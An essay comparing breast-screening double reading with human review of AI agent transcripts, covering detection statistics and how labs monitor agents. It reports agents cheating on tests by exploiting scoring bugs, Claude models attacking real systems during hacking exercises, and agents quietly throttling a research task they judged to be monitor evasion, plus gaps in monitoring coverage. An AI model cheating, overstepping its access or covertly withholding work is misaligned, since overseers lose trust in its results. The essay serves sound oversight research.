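# Lessons from radiology double reading for human review of long AI transcripts

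## Screening mammograms and reviewing agent transcripts: the two tasks

Breast screening uses routine X-rays, called mammograms, to find cancers early in women who have no symptoms. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women from the age of 50 up to 71 for a mammogram every three years. Two trained readers judge each woman's images (double reading), and if they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides (arbitration). In 2024/25, the latest year with official figures, the programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026).

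People who test AI agents do a similar job. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its transcript is the full log of the run, including messages, any visible reasoning, tool calls and their results. Reviewers search transcripts for failures, meaning events that affect whether people can trust the agent, such as cheating on a test, falsely reporting success or taking an unauthorised action.

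The comparison is useful because screening researchers have measured how people find rare targets in mostly normal material, including in one trial of more than a million women. Transcript review has far less evidence of that kind. The two tasks also differ in ways that limit what carries over, and "A review plan for ten thousand transcripts" covers those limits.

### The mammogram reader

A reader judges one woman at a time from four images, two views of each breast. In a trial at 46 English screening centres, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), 360 readers examined the mammograms of 1,194,147 women. About half the readers were radiologists, and most of the others were radiographers with advanced training. They worked in batches of roughly 40 women (the median was 35), with each batch containing one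 machine's cases from one day. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes. Readers must judge at least 5,000 cases a year to keep their accreditation.

That leaves little time for each woman. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues used the time stamps from the same trial and found a median of 36 seconds per case (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024). The mean was 69 seconds because some cases take much longer. The pace also changes over a session, as "Reader fatigue: the English trial of reading order" describes.

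The reader looks for known signs of cancer, including spiculated masses (lumps with spiky edges), asymmetries between the breasts and distortions in the tissue pattern. The reader then either passes the case as normal or recalls the woman for further tests. In the 2016 trial, screening found cancer in 0.88% of women. The centres recalled about 4.1% of women, and about 21% of those recalled had cancer. At the 0.88% detection rate, about one in four batches of 35 cases, the median size, contains at least one detected cancer, and a reader who does the minimum 5,000 cases a year sees about 44 detected cancers.

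### The transcript reviewer

Transcripts have no standard length. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests agents on long tasks and generates thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes one set of 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from agents built on nine models that attempted 71 hacking exercises.

Newer runs are longer still. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers who face hundreds or thousands of pages of agent activity, and examines one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning research paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and delegated work to sub-agents 79 times. The run generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and 89% of them came from the sub-agents. By the rule of thumb that a token is three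 quarters of an English word, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 650 hours. A screening reader gets through a minimum year's caseload in under 100 hours of reading. Nobody reads such a run from end to end, so a reviewer has to choose which parts to look at before judging anything.

The length of a transcript matters more because reviewers don't know what to look for or where. Pilditch and colleagues point out that a reviewer must connect events at distant points in the transcript. A finished research paper may also look sound but contain invented data or citations, and it is unclear what would count as success in such open-ended work.

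Transcript reviewers also have no fixed list of targets. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, staff of the AI Security Institute and several other organisations advise analysts to explore a sample of transcripts before deciding what to look for (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). In their example, models had scored unexpectedly low on hacking exercises. The analysts read some low-scoring transcripts and found that the agents were declining to carry out key steps. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search turned up a few cases, but the models had refused in many different ways, and some transcripts contained clear refusals with none of those words. Refusals are among the easier targets to define. To identify an unauthorised action, the reviewer has to know what the agent had permission to do, and may have to reconstruct that from instructions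 many pages earlier.

### Measuring accuracy when targets are rare

The share of cases a reader gets right is a misleading measure of the reader's performance, as Metz (1979) explained in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*. If 5% of patients have a disease, a doctor who ignores the evidence and declares every patient healthy is right 95% of the time. In English screening, the same doctor would be right more than 99% of the time and would find no cancers.

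So researchers score the two kinds of case separately. A true positive (TP) is a case with the target that the reader flags, and a false negative (FN) is one the reader passes. A false positive (FP) is a normal case that the reader flags, or a false alarm; a true negative (TN) is a normal case that the reader passes. The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the reader catches, TP / (TP + FN).
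- Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader correctly passes, TN / (TN + FP). The false alarm rate is one minus this.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that prove to be true cases, TP / (TP + FP).
- Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the target is present.

Metz uses two imaginary tests to show that equally accurate tests can make different errors. Each covers 1,200 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Test A finds 140 of the ill patients and raises 100 false alarms. Test B finds 80 and raises 40 false alarms. Both are right in 1,040 of the 1,200 cases, or 87%, but test B misses twice as many ill patients. Which test is better depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a false alarm does.

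Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a failure, a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. This prevalence is an assumption, and real rates will vary with the agent, the task and the definition of a failure. Suppose also that the reviewer has a sensitivity of 70% and raises a false alarm on 3% of normal transcripts. Both figures are close to those seen in breast screening. *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, a study of the Flemish programme, cites about 70% as the share of participants' cancers that screening programmes detect, and the counts in the 2016 English trial imply false alarms for about 3.3% of women without cancer.

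The reviewer catches 7 of the 10 failures and misses 3. The reviewer also flags 3% of the 9,990 normal transcripts, or about 300. Of the roughly 307 flagged transcripts, 7 are real failures, so the positive predictive value is about 2.3%. Whoever investigates the flagged transcripts will open more than 40 for each failure found. The reviewer's overall accuracy is 97%, lower than the 99.9% that a reviewer would score by never flagging anything.

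Most of this comes from the prevalence. With sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

positive predictive value = *s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

If the same reviewer screened mammograms from 10,000 women, 88 of whom had cancer, with the same 70% sensitivity and 3% false-alarm rate, the positive predictive value would be about 17%. To reach even 20% on the transcripts without losing sensitivity, the reviewer would have to cut false alarms from 3% of normal transcripts to about 0.3%.

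### How well a reader separates cases, and where the reader draws the line

A reviewer who flags less will raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures, and will be no better at telling failures from normal work. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate this ability from how readily a reviewer flags.

The theory assumes that each case leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion. Cases with the target arouse more suspicion on average than cases without it, but the two groups overlap because some cancers look faint and some healthy tissue looks alarming. The reader must pick a level of suspicion, called the decision threshold, above which to flag a case. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. As long as the groups overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

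Two numbers describe such a reader. The first, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The second, the criterion *c*, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

*c* = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the reviewer in the example, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(3%) is −1.88, which gives a d′ of 2.4 and a criterion of 0.68. A positive criterion means the reader is reluctant to flag.

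Moving only the threshold, with d′ fixed at 2.4, gives the figures below. The calculation uses the simplifying assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Failures caught, of 10 (average) | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 53% | 5.3 | 100 | 5% |
| As in the example | 3% | 70% | 7.0 | 300 | 2.3% |
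| Lax | 10% | 87% | 8.7 | 999 | 0.9% |

All three rows could describe one person on three different days, or three equally skilled people who differ on what deserves a closer look. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves a reader along this curve. Raising the curve, so that sensitivity is higher at the same false alarm rate, would take better training or a clearer view of the evidence.

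Thresholds vary widely in practice. Recall rates at a first screening have ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States, according to an international comparison cited in *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*. The same paper cites earlier research in which high recall rates did not significantly improve cancer detection. This is consistent with the theory, because once a reader flags most suspicious cases, the curve is nearly flat and a laxer threshold adds mainly false alarms. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's skill unless someone also knows how many flags were correct and how many failures the reviewer missed.

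### How screening programmes find their misses

Knowing that requires evidence beyond the reader's own judgement. If readers recall a woman, further tests provide it, including a biopsy if the suspicion persists. If they pass her as normal, the programme has no immediate check and has to wait.

Some of the missing information comes from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, an official explainer from 2020, puts the number in England at about 6,000 a year. *Breast screening*, the official English guidance updated in November 2024, requires screening services to record these cancers and review the earlier mammograms. At least two readers independently examine the earlier images without seeing those from the diagnosis, and note anything abnormal and how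 suspicious it looks. They then open the later images to check that the sign they noted is where the cancer was. A case counts as "unsatisfactory" only if the cancer is obvious and every reader would have recalled the woman. If the readers disagree at all, the case goes into a milder category for cases with learning points.

For every 1,000 women screened, the guidance gives about 9 cancers found at screening and about 3 interval cancers. Of the interval cancers, roughly 80% were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% had signs so subtle that most readers would not have flagged them, and 7% were cancers that most readers would have caught. That last group is about one in 5,000 women screened.

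Sensitivity therefore depends on what counts as a miss. Finding nine cancers out of twelve gives a sensitivity of 75%, but no reader could have found most of the other three, and some were not yet visible. The 2024 analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues has 8,761 cancers found at screening and 2,046 that appeared within three years, a sensitivity of 81%. They caution that the registry returns may be incomplete, and any missing cancers would make the true figure lower. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) gives a pooled estimate of 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a single reader. Among 1,000 women, 7 of them with cancer, that reader would find about 5 cancers, miss 2 and raise 50 false alarms. The three studies behind the estimate followed women for one, two and three years, so they did not all count misses in the same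 way.

In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues (2020) had panels of radiologists re-examine mammograms taken two years before the Norwegian screening programme detected 1,225 cancers. The panels judged that 22% of the cancers had been missed and 32% had shown minimal signs, while the other 46% had shown no signs. The 22% is not directly comparable with the English 7%, because these cancers were found at a later screening round and the panels also had the diagnostic images, which make signs on an earlier mammogram much easier to spot. Hovda and colleagues caution that a visible sign on an old image need not mean that screening failed.

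These checks come late and involve hindsight, but they identify cancers that a programme's readers passed and provide images to learn from. Transcripts have no equivalent of a cancer registry. Pilditch and colleagues note that agreement between AI judges does not establish that their labels are correct, and that the ground truth for checking them is usually a human expert's validated judgement. In the worked example, the 3 missed failures would be mixed in with roughly 9,690 transcripts that the reviewer had rightly passed. Unless someone reviewed the passed transcripts again, nobody could tell whether the reviewer's sensitivity was 70% or 40%.

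## How agent transcripts are reviewed now

People read very few agent transcripts from start to finish. Software usually searches a large set first, an AI model judges some or all of it, and a person opens the few transcripts the software picks out. A failure can be missed at any of these stages, often before a reviewer sees it.

### Hacking exercises at the UK AI Security Institute

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed the 6,390 hacking transcripts. In each exercise, the agent had to search a computer system for a hidden piece of text, called the flag, and submit it. Each of the nine models made ten attempts at every exercise. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The newest models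 solved 55% of the exercises at least once, and the institute wanted to know whether such scores reflected what the models could do.

Staff began by reading a sample of failed attempts from ten exercises, looking for signs of software bugs or a badly configured agent. Ten exercises account for 900 transcripts, so they read at most 14% of the set. They also left out the successful attempts, which would include any successful cheating.

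They then looked for ways to count what they had noticed. The worst fault showed up in transcript length. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which the institute calls B4, had around 800 messages, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 was entering its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its low score was therefore weak evidence of its hacking ability.

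The set-up required agents to call a tool in every message, but three models did so less than 75% of the time. Each lapse triggered an automatic prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the context window. UK AISI thought different instructions might raise the rate of tool calls. Two models also made little use of their reasoning mode, although staff had set it to "high".

Giving up was harder to count because agents expressed it in many different ways. Three models wrote long messages of resignation, one of which opened with "My dearest friend". As an attempt went on, these messages became more common and tool calls became rarer. To measure how often agents gave up, the institute had GPT-4.1 read each message separately and mark whether it matched a given statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". On unsolved exercises, three models made such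 statements in 20% to 60% of their messages.

Different methods could give quite different impressions of the same model. GPT-4.1 found almost nothing in the messages of B5, one of the newest models, while a keyword search found a stock refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. Both results can be right, because a single refusal among several hundred messages hardly changes the share of messages that are refusals but still counts as an affected transcript. The results could also differ because GPT-4.1 read only a subset of the exercises.

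Cost explains much of the reliance on AI. Checking 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per statement at the same rate. Many of the transcripts exceed 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all.

The institute spot-checked both positive and negative labels from GPT-4.1, and acknowledged that a statistical check would have been better. It also called for a stricter protocol for manual reading, with a sampling method that could bound estimates of how common a problem is. The review mainly checked whether the scores were valid, so it provides little evidence of how well the same methods would find deception or unauthorised actions.

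### Cheating, and why scores are not enough

Cheating raises a model's score, unlike refusals, which lower it. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, built AI tools to search its own evaluation transcripts for cheating. Staff used the tools to find examples and fix the evaluations. Some agents had found the flags for hacking exercises in online blogs, and others had exploited bugs in the scoring code. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes both cases in a survey of such problems.

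For rare behaviour of this kind, Dubois and colleagues, who include CAISI staff, suggest searching in two passes. First, a broad monitor flags, for example, every transcript in which the agent used the internet. A person then reads the flagged transcripts and decides which ones involve cheating. The person can find only cheating in transcripts that the first pass flags, so a search for internet use would miss an agent that exploited a scoring bug without going online.

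Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a score safely without reading logs. People take a high score to mean that an agent has an ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent is safe to use. The paper collects cases in which each of these inferences failed:

- A scoring bug in one benchmark led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.
- Half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench, a test made from real programming problems, were ones that the projects' maintainers would not have accepted.
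- Some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

The paper also re-examines a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Faulty and ambiguous tasks had led the test to understate by nearly 50% how often agents could solve the same task on all five attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not remove the need for log analysis, because designers cannot foresee every exploit and more capable agents will probably find more of them. They also argue that checking results is not enough, because some failures leave the result unchanged. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same output as one that never considered it. They accept that log analysis is imperfect and claim only that it is necessary. Their examples support that claim well, but a reader or a tool caught every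 one of them, so they don't show how much goes unnoticed.

For rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, the paper recommends designing the search to miss as little as possible, because a person can easily dismiss the false alarms. This works when a flag is quick to check, but less well for suspected deception, where a reviewer may have to piece together what the agent knew and when. At more than 40 flagged transcripts per failure, as in the earlier worked example, slow checks take a lot of reviewer time.

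### The seven-step procedure

Dubois and colleagues combined current practice into a procedure that other evaluators can follow:

1. **Define the purpose.** Analysts decide what question the logs should answer. They also establish how the scoring worked, which tools the agent had and what instructions it received.
2. **Prepare a database.** They remove incomplete runs and put the rest into a common format. They may add the official solution to each task, which makes an unintended shortcut easier to recognise.
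3. **Explore the logs.** They read some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. Good candidates include runs that hit a limit and successes after suspiciously few steps. Analysts should deliberately take more from rare but important categories.
4. **Refine the question.** "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did the agent refuse?", with a list of signs to look for, including indirect ones such as changing the subject.
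5. **Develop a monitor.** They give an AI model precise definitions, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The model should explain its verdict and cite the relevant passage, because models sometimes report content that isn't there. Long transcripts may need splitting, since models can overlook material in the middle.
6. **Validate the monitor.** People label a sample that covers every category and includes borderline cases. Ideally they do so without seeing the monitor's labels, for reasons that "Readers who are shown the machine's verdict" explains. If the monitor reports only positives, people should also read some of the transcripts it passed.
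7. **Use the results.** Analysts may act on individual cases, for example by closing a loophole in a test, or use the labels in a statistical analysis.

The sixth step is the closest to how screening programmes look back at mammograms their readers passed. However, it measures the monitor against human labels, which it treats as the truth. In the paper's example, a single researcher labelled the validation set, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective.

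The monitor in that example scored 0.998 on a measure called F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect score is 1. The result is impressive, but F1 depends heavily on prevalence. The reviewer from the earlier example, with 70% sensitivity and 3% false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.81 on a set in which half the transcripts contain a failure, but 0.04 on a set with one failure per 1,000 transcripts. Refusals were common enough in these logs for analysts to notice them in a small sample, so the 0.998 is weak evidence about how a monitor would do on rare failures. Dubois and colleagues list as open questions how large a validation set should be and how much a monitor's reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

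### OpenAI's monitors

AI companies also monitor the agents their own staff use, and the volumes there are far larger. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads an agent's whole conversation, including the reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the end. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs over five months. It raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at moderate severity, which went to people for review. Many of those came from deliberate tests. The alerts therefore led people to read fewer than one run in 10,000.

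OpenAI also compared the monitor with its employees. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through formal channels, and others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because the employees happened to notice problems while doing their own work and were not reviewing transcripts for failures. The comparison also would not reveal failures that both the monitor and the employees missed.

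Evaluations before release can miss failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after building new evaluations and adding a monitor that follows entire runs. By October, OpenAI was monitoring every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. That same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had used in July.

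### Anthropic's monitors and searches

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. A summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the share of internal traffic that its monitors read. Both monitors are Claude models that work after the event:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
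| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent set-ups | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read the remaining 50 or so runs a week by hand. These researchers work in AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems in check even if they are misaligned.

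The losses at each stage multiply:

share of failures confirmed = share monitored × monitor's sensitivity × share the filter keeps × reviewers' sensitivity

If each of the last three figures were 90%, a value chosen only for illustration, people would confirm 73% of the failures in fully monitored traffic, 18% in traffic monitored at 25%, and about one in 700 in traffic monitored at 0.2%. This calculation treats each failure as a single output or tool call. If a failure shows in four tool calls, each with an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor has a 68% chance of reading at least one of them. At 0.2%, the chance is still below 1%. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind the report's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

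In an internal experiment, Anthropic asked several Claude agents to find training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook, and researchers followed their progress mainly through automated scores, summaries and the datasets the agents produced. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, one agent became concerned that the work amounted to evading safety monitoring. It decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and other agents followed after it wrote this in the notebook. For three days, nobody read the agents' notes, and the automated scores looked normal.

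Eventually someone thought progress was slow, opened the notebook and found out why. A news item carried by Webull describes a refusal that staff caught in a manual review after three days, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* places the episode in section 5.2.2 of Anthropic's report. The agents had openly recorded their decision in the notebook, and the researchers would have had a much harder time explaining the slow progress without that record.

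Human review can also fail because reviewers never receive any flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period in which Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without those filters. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to act on. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts with another Claude model. Outside deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them.

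Test runs received less attention than staff use. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before the summer of 2026 it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. The weakness of this approach became clear when the company learned that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left the connection open.

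Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which a model could have gone online. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A person would have needed about 153,000 hours to review the flagged transcripts at one minute each.

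Finding the right transcripts did not ensure that reviewers interpreted them correctly. The models' visible reasoning repeatedly mentioned a simulation, so in July Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed they were in one. Staff later reread the transcripts more carefully, reran the models with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and Anthropic said it should not have relied solely on the models' stated beliefs.

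New automated monitors made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested them on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They missed the most serious one because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. People and monitors may therefore miss the same failure if both accept the agent's explanation without checking it.

After the incidents, Anthropic added a monitor that can alert a person and stop a test run before the agent carries out a dangerous action. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal agent use.

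### No miss rate for human reviewers

None of these accounts gives a measured miss rate for the people who read transcripts. The studies in "How far people and models agree on agent transcripts" mostly measure agreement instead.

The most direct evidence of human error comes from a related task, in which people review flags raised by Anthropic's monitors on the environments where its models train. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic gives no rate for these mistakes and says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The same mistake could easily go unnoticed in transcript review, because the records look the same whether or not a flag was dismissed correctly.

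A team could start to measure this without reading millions of transcripts. At Anthropic, for example, a second researcher could judge some of the 50 runs that people already read each week, without seeing the first researcher's verdict. This would reveal some of the first researcher's misses, but not failures that the monitors had let through or that both researchers overlooked.

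## What a second reader adds, and the cases both readers miss

A second reader catches some of the cancers that the first reader missed, but the programme pays for twice as much reading and may recall more healthy women. Screening researchers have measured both the benefit and the drawbacks. They have also followed women after a normal result to estimate how many cancers both readers missed (shared misses).

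### The Dutch series of 99,013 mammograms

The clearest figures come from *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), which followed 99,013 consecutive screening examinations in the southern Netherlands. Thirteen radiologists took part, each reading at least 10,000 mammograms a year. Two of them judged each examination, and the second was blinded to the first's verdict. The programme recalled a woman if either radiologist flagged her, with no arbitration, so the second reader could add recalls but not cancel them.

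| | First reader | Added by second reader | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 (3.0%) | 612 | 3,540 (3.6%) |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.2 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| Recalls per cancer found | 4.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13%. There were about 7.5 extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with 4.8 recalls for each cancer the first reader found. The ratio is higher for the second reader because the first has already picked out most of the obvious cancers. The extra recalls were somewhat easier on the women, since 69% of them had further imaging but no biopsy, compared with 59% of those the first reader recalled.

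The second reader spends much more time per cancer found than the first. The second reader judged about 1,200 examinations for each extra cancer, while the first judged about 160 for each cancer found. At the English mean of 69 seconds a case, that is 23 hours of reading per extra cancer, compared with 3 hours per cancer for the first reader. A screening programme can spare that time, but a team that needs an hour for each transcript would spend 1,200 hours on the same number of second readings, and would probably find less if failures are rarer than cancers.

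Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists may read differently when they know that a colleague will check the same case. If this makes them less careful, a radiologist working alone would find more than 616 cancers, and a second reader would add fewer than 82. Both radiologists could also see whether the radiographer who took the images would have recalled the woman, which may have made them agree more often.

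### The cancers that only the second reader finds

English data show a similar gain in a much larger group. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 of the centres in the trial of reading order. These centres found 7,055 cancers, of which only the second reader had flagged 627, or 8.9%. Second readers were blinded at only 12 of the centres, according to Yee, in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*

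Double reading lowered recalls here, whereas it raised them in the Dutch study. First readers flagged 4.76% of women, and at least one reader flagged 6.19%, but the centres recalled only 4.08% because they settled disagreements by arbitration or discussion (see "Independent reading against consensus reading"). Second readers flagged about 11,600 women whom first readers had passed, or 18 for each extra cancer. Most of the potential false alarms therefore took up a colleague's time but didn't lead to further tests for the women. The Dutch figure of 7.5 recalls per cancer applies to programmes that act on every flag.

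The extra cancers differed from the rest. Some were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still inside the milk ducts. Others were invasive, meaning they had spread into the surrounding tissue. Pathologists grade invasive cancers from 1 to 3, and grade 3 cancers tend to grow fastest.

| English cancers | Flagged by first reader | Flagged by second reader only |
|---|---|---|
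| DCIS, share of cancers | 22.0% | 30.5% |
| Mean size of invasive cancers | 16.7 mm | 14.2 mm |
| Grade 1, share of invasive cancers | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Grade 3, share of invasive cancers | 20.9% | 14.9% |

Other programmes show the same pattern. In the Dutch series, 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found were grade 1, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 Norwegian women. Of the cancers found at screening, 23% were flagged by only one of the two readers. These had a median diameter of 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for cancers that both readers flagged.

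Some small, slow-growing cancers would never have caused symptoms in a woman's lifetime, so finding them exposes her to treatment she did not need (overdiagnosis). Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports an estimate that 19% of cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening are overdiagnosed. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* gives 3.7% to 9.5% of cancers found at screening, for a programme that screens every three years. Both estimates cover screening as a whole, and the share could be higher among cancers that only a second reader finds.

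The European Commission pooled three studies with 235,708 mammograms and found 22% fewer interval cancers with double reading, 172 rather than 220 per 100,000 examinations. Finding only harmless cancers would not have produced this reduction, so some of the extra cancers that second readers found must have mattered. However, much of this evidence predates digital mammography, and the Commission found no estimates of the effect on deaths.

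This reassurance, and the objection itself, may not carry over to transcripts. A faint sign on a mammogram often comes from a small cancer, but a failure that leaves only a faint sign in a transcript isn't necessarily minor. An agent that hides a serious unauthorised action may leave less evidence than one that openly cheats on a test, so the failures that only a second reviewer finds could include some of the worst.

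### The price of an extra cancer in Barcelona

Double reading may not be worth the money. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) used records of 28,636 women in a Barcelona programme where four radiologists read the images. Double reading found 148 cancers (5.17 per 1,000 women), and the first reader alone would have found 137 (4.78 per 1,000). The 11 extra cancers cost €183,523, or €16,684 each, about twice the average of €8,287 per cancer under single reading.

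Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective with digital mammograms, though they called their results inconclusive. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, but 11 cancers is a small number, and the 8% relative gain matches the European Commission's pooled figure. Coolen and colleagues found a clear difference using more than three times as many examinations and a test designed for paired readings.

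Unsurprisingly, an extra cancer also costs more to find than the average one. Whether €16,684 is too much depends on what earlier detection is worth to the woman, and Posso and colleagues did not measure long-term health. In the Netherlands, a screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than 10% of that paid for radiologists, so Coolen and colleagues doubted that single reading would save much. The Dutch second reader also found about 0.8 extra cancers per 1,000 women, twice as many as in Barcelona, which alone would halve the reading cost per extra cancer.

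Staff accounted for about 72% of the added cost in Barcelona, and further tests for most of the rest. Staff would probably account for an even larger share in transcript review, where one case can take hours to read and a false alarm doesn't harm a patient.

### Two readers with independent errors

If one reader catches 70% of cancers, a second reader with the same sensitivity might be expected to catch 70% of the remainder. This would be true if their errors were statistically independent, so that a miss by one reader made a miss by the other no more likely. With sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂, the share of cancers that both would miss is

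(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)

If two readers each catch 70% of failures and their misses are independent, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the pair would catch 91%. In the earlier example of 10 failures among 10,000 transcripts, a second reviewer would cut the number missed from 3 to about 1.

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, provide the data to test this. They took 401,682 women from the English trial whose second reader reported being blinded. Of these, 315,395 had attended screening before, and 5,577 of them had a cancer that doctors found at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. The two readers had judged these 5,577 women as follows:

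| | Second reader flagged | Second reader passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flagged | 2,564 | 211 | 2,775 |
| First reader passed | 338 | 2,464 | 2,802 |
| Total | 2,902 | 2,675 | 5,577 |

The first reader missed the cancer in 50.2% of the women, and the second missed it in 48.0%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in 24.1% of the women, or about 1,344. Both actually missed it in 2,464, which is 83% more. With independent errors, the second reader would also have caught 52% of the cancers the first reader missed, the same share as among all the cancers. The second reader caught 338 of those 2,802, or 12%.

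The same calculation for women at their first screen gives about 217 expected shared misses against 461 observed. *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) also found more shared misses than independence predicts, using Danish data. Among 54,808 women, 578 had a cancer that appeared at screening or before the next round. One reader caught 65.6% of these cancers and the other 61.6%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 76 cancers, but both missed about 150. Together, the readers reached a sensitivity of 72.0%, compared with the 87% that independence would give.

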